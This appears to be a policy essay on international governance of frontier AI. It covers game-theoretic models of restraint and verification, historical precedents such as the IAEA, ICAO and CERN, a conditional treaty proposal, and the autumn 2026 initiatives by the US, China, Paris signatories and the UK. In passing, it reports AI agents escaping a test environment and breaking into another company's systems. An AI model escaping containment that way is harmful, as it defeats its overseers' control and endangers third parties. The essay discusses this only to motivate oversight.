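The trade-off between strict terms and broad participation is unusual for frontier AI because nearly all the developers are in the US and China. A strict agreement between those two countries would cover most of the problem, while one without them would cover very little, even if all 191 other UN member states joined. A strict agreement therefore needs few members, but they must include the US and China, which are the hardest to persuade.

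The 2020 paper argued that a well-designed central body could be better than the existing patchwork, but that a badly designed one that states could not later change might be worse. Cihon and his co-authors expected fragmentation to persist and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organized themselves. The evidence since then has been mixed. Legislators have converged on one definition of an AI system, and the OECD has absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, but governments have created new bodies faster than they have merged old ones.

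In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) start from what is politically possible and see three obstacles to cooperation: AI is central to competition between states, international institutions work badly, and governments disagree about which AI problems matter most. A new central body would have to overcome all three before it could start work. They therefore recommend strengthening the existing regime complex by coordinating its institutions better and giving them more capacity. Small improvements in one institution could then support changes in another.

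That advice suits functions that some institution already performs. For example, better funding would help the network of AI safety institutes test models in more languages. The advice is less useful for functions that no existing body can perform, such as inspecting a developer against its will. The three obstacles also affect existing bodies, as the CCW's twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons show.

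### When both sides would prefer restraint

Competition between states, the first of those obstacles, can prevent an agreement even if both sides would benefit from it. Suppose two states each decide whether to hold back a dangerous line of AI development or race ahead with it. Each cell of the table gives the value of the outcome to state A, then to state B. The numbers are invented, and at first only their ranking matters.

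| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side gains by secretly breaking its promise.

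Verification can solve it, under conditions that the same numbers make fairly precise. Suppose inspectors catch a state that cheats with probability *p*, and the other state then starts racing too, so that the cheat gets 2 instead of 4. On average, cheating is worth

4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*

Keeping the promise is worth 3, so a state does better by keeping it only if *p* is more than 50%. False alarms raise this threshold. If inspectors wrongly accuse a law-abiding state 20% of the time and the agreement then collapses, keeping the promise is worth only 2.8, and *p* has to exceed 60%.

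Detection deters less when it comes late. If the cheat has gained enough of a lead to get 3 even after inspectors catch it, cheating is worth 4 − *p*, which beats 3 unless detection is certain. An inspectorate that reliably uncovers a secret project after two years might be adequate for a technology that develops slowly but nearly useless for AI.

All this assumes that winning the race is worth more than mutual restraint. A government might instead believe that the winner could lose control of what it built. If racing alone is worth only 2.5, each state does better to hold back when the other does. Each would still race if it expected the other to, and with these numbers it would need to be more than two-thirds confident of the other's restraint before holding back. Verification would then reassure two states that want to comply, which is much easier than deterring two that want to cheat.

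Much of the disagreement about whether an AI treaty is feasible is about which set of numbers describes the leaders of the US and China. American statements fit the first set better. After President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Xi has called for joint work on safety, but that is weak evidence for the second set, because a state that is behind has good reason to want the state ahead to show restraint.

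### Four possible institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies tasks that might need an international body and groups them into four models. Several of its authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they were helping to design institutions that might oversee their own employers.

| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
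|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | The IPCC | Little research to draw on; political pressure | The UN's Scientific Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and help countries apply them; perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO (aviation), the IAEA (nuclear energy), the Financial Action Task Force (money laundering) | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology | Standards bodies and the testing network, without power over developers |
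| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give countries access to advanced AI, and perhaps develop it | Gavi (vaccines), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | The same models can do harm; many countries lack the infrastructure to use them | WAICO's plan to match countries with suppliers |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety research | CERN (particle physics), ITER (nuclear fusion) | Getting access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from those companies | Nothing on a similar scale |

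Governments have made the most progress on scientific commissions, the model that requires the least of them. Members can all ignore a commission's report, whereas a governance organization would have to tell someone to stop an activity.

Ho and colleagues also matched each function to the problems it could address. Only two functions clearly help with geopolitical risk, meaning the pressure on states to neglect safety for fear of falling behind. These are monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, such as the specialized chips that developers need to train large models. In 2023, the researchers found no efforts to monitor compliance, and the only effort they found to control inputs was export controls, through which the US, Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

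Export controls are a poor substitute for a joint system, since one side imposes them on the other. They may also make an agreement harder to reach. China would have less reason to let inspectors count its chips if it expected Washington to use the count to tighten the controls. The US tightened its controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met.

The four models could support one another. Ho and his co-authors tentatively suggest that access to advanced AI could be a reward for states that accept safety rules. This might attract countries without their own developers, but it offers nothing to the US or China, which already have the technology. Ho and his co-authors also expect monitoring to be very difficult across major geopolitical divides, though they think rival powers could share an interest in safety.

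### Nuclear inspectors, aviation rules and a physics laboratory

The IAEA opened in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons have to let its inspectors check that they are not diverting material to make bombs. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. The agency deserves some of the credit, but so do alliances, American pressure and the cost of a weapons programme. It is hard to determine the agency's share because historians can't observe what would have happened without inspections.

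The International Atomic Energy Agency's failures are at least as instructive as its successes. Before 1991, its inspectors mainly visited sites that governments had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret programme. States then agreed on a protocol that gives the agency wider access in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors correctly found in 1992 that the government's account of its plutonium did not add up. The international response failed to stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

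Nuclear inspections depend on three conditions:

- A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and impossible to copy.
- The US and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear powers, even at the height of their rivalry.
- The treaty did not require the five recognized nuclear powers to open their own arsenals to the agency.

AI partly meets the first condition. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, only a few companies can make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. The finished model is also a file that a thief or an ally can copy.

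On the second condition, the US and China may well share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. The third condition is harder to meet, because inspectors would have to look inside the US and China, where the frontier developers are. An AI agency that followed the IAEA's example would inspect other countries but not these two.

A better nuclear precedent for that situation is the 1987 treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and counted the missiles. The treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspection of their most sensitive equipment. However, they accepted it after four decades of rivalry, and the missiles were large objects whose number neither side could quickly double in secret.

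ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets standards for matters such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and accident investigation. It has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999, but it can't ground an aircraft. A member that does not follow a standard may notify the agency of the difference. Other governments provide the enforcement. The US restricts airlines from countries whose oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and the EU bans airlines it considers unsafe. Flying has become far safer since the 1940s. Better engines, navigation and training account for much of that, and ICAO helped to spread some of them.

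Aviation standards work because an airline needs permission to land. A government could likewise refuse market access to models from companies that had not passed agreed tests. This is probably the most promising feature of the comparison, since it doesn't require inspectors to enter a reluctant country. A large market such as the EU could start alone. This approach would work well against a company that wants paying customers, but badly against a free model that anyone can download or a system that its developer uses only internally.

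Aviation also has an advantage over AI because an airline can't conceal a crash, and investigators publish what they learn. A developer whose agent escapes its test environment may be the only one who knows, unless a law or an agreement requires it to report the escape.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 member states. Its physicists discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012, and a CERN scientist invented the World Wide Web. The founders wanted machines that no European country could afford alone. They also excluded military work and required the laboratory to publish its results, so members had little reason to fear that a partner would take a valuable secret for itself.

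A "CERN for AI" could mean a laboratory that builds frontier models or one that studies how to make them safe, and the comparison with CERN supports the second much better. Frontier models are expensive, like particle accelerators, but several companies already own the machines needed to build them, and the results have obvious commercial and military uses. Members would argue from the start about who may use the models. Methods for testing a model or detecting deception are more like physics results, because a country loses little when others use them too. Even so, researchers would need companies to let them study their best models, whereas CERN never had to rely on a private competitor for access to what it studies.

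### How much history can settle

One successful case can disprove a claim that something is impossible, as the missile inspections did for the claim that rival powers never let each other inspect sensitive sites. Historical cases can also suggest what a design depends on, such as ICAO's reliance on landing rights, so that a negotiator can look for an equivalent. They can't be used to estimate the odds of success, because there are only a handful of comparable institutions and what each one governs differs from AI in several ways at once.

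The choice of cases is also biased, because advocates tend to cite organizations that survived and became famous. In 1946 the US proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would have owned or controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because inspections would have begun while the US still had its bombs. Those talks may resemble the position of the US and China more closely than anything the IAEA has done, because they took place early, while one side was ahead and the technology was changing quickly.

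Payoff tables have the opposite weakness. Their conclusions follow with certainty from the numbers, but somebody has to supply the numbers. Two analysts could accept every step above and still disagree about a treaty because one thinks leaders fear losing to a rival and the other thinks they fear losing control. More theory can't settle that disagreement, but evidence from leaders' private papers, or from decisions in which leaders gave something up, might.

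Sceptics also object that a successful central body might be unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers only states that tested a bomb before 1967, and it has kept that division ever since. An AI agency that licensed a few laboratories and forbade others to catch up could similarly protect the lead of the companies and countries already in front. Regular reviews and a voice for countries without developers would reduce this danger, but they would also give the leading states less reason to join, which is another form of the trade-off between breadth and depth.

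### A treaty with triggers

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals made since 2023 and suggested a "conditional AI safety treaty". This treaty would leave most AI development alone and impose obligations only once certain conditions were met.

The first trigger is the amount of computing used to develop a model. Above a threshold, developers would have to accept audits of the model, their information security and their internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. The second trigger is an audit that reveals unacceptable risks, in which case the institutes could order a pause in development.

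Suppose a company plans a training run above the threshold. Auditors might find that the model can help design a pathogen and would be easy to steal. Under the treaty, the company would have to stop until it had reduced the risk. The UK's institute has no power to require this today.

A state may find it easier to accept a possible pause than a certain one, particularly if it doubts that dangerous models are close. Computing is also one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders can hope to measure. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Ho and his co-authors cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that cost $1 billion to train when the treaty took effect would cost $10 million four years later. Part of that fall comes from methods that use less computing, so developers could eventually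 train a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. Negotiators would have to keep lowering it, and each time more companies would have a reason to object.

The second trigger depends on judgement, because the institutes would need to agree on what counts as unacceptable. So far they have agreed only on parts of how to run a test. The existing network also doesn't include China, so if its present members oversaw the treaty, China would be letting its rivals' agencies decide when its companies must stop.

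### The proposals of autumn 2026

Heads of government took up some of these ideas in September 2026, after AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems that summer. Four initiatives followed within ten weeks, but they contain far more statements of intent than agreements.

| Initiative | What participants agreed | What remained a proposal or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries, 21 a day later, and the European Commission endorsed a joint statement | An international institution, mandatory testing, shared reporting of incidents |
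| US-China summit, late September | To hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents | Who staffs the channel and what must follow an alert |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Six governments and ten companies, among others, committed themselves to a common framework for evaluation and risk management | The framework itself |
| Manchester Compact, announced on 30 November | Nothing yet | Four principles for the G20 to agree in 2027 |

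The first began with Norway and Finland. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes that Canada would join. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body. Støre described the obstacle bluntly, saying he heard the American president say that "the only thing that matters is beating China in the competition".

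The statement, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls on UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. This comes close to the governance organization that Ho and his co-authors described, but the leaders committed only to exploring the idea. Their call for "mandatory" testing before release is also oddly worded, because they address it to companies and do not say that governments should require the tests.

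Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, lists the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as the most important absences on 22 September. The signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which gives the statement some breadth beyond the West. It has little leverage over frontier developers except through the EU, whose market and AI Act they can't easily ignore.

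### Washington and Beijing

A few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, made their own arrangement. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The close wording suggests that officials negotiated the text line by line.

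The US-China agreement was still a modest step. Wu's Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued working groups that could stop problems from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same article, Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

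An incident channel makes sense even in a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't require either side to slow down. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, both governments would want to know quickly that it was not an attack, and the channel could prevent that misunderstanding. It would not reveal whether either government was secretly training a dangerous model.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged coordination on safety risks so that AI stays under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. The leaders may have reached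 one that China chose not to publicize, or Bessent may have overstated a general remark. Without a joint text, nobody can hold either side to an agreement. Neither government seems to have announced whether the November round of the dialogue took place.

Trump also used the Shenzhen meeting to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position is compatible with bilateral talks, which the US can end at any time, but much harder to reconcile with the institution that Støre and his colleagues want.

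### Paris and Manchester

The Paris declaration is more practical than the September statement because companies signed it too, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the other signatories. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the original list.

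The signatories committed to common standards and tools for evaluating frontier models, and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They see a role for the existing network of government testers in making results comparable. Roberts and his co-authors recommended this approach of building on existing bodies. The companies also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, though this requires little of them for now in countries where no authority has set such standards.

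Britain's proposal is the least advanced, but it has the most suitable forum. According to the British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's presidency in 2027. He set out four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
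- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that these ideas were meant to start a conversation, and that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Permanent outside staff could see projects before a company announced them, which matters because late detection causes restraint to break down. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the UK could try this with willing companies before any international agreement.

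The G20 includes the US, China, India, Japan and the EU, so an agreement there would fill most of the gaps in the September statement. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump had rejected global rules 11 days before Burnham spoke. The first principle should cause few problems, since the US and China already say humans must stay in control. Their response to independent checks on developers is a much better test of whether they mean it. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, which will give governments specific wording to accept or reject.
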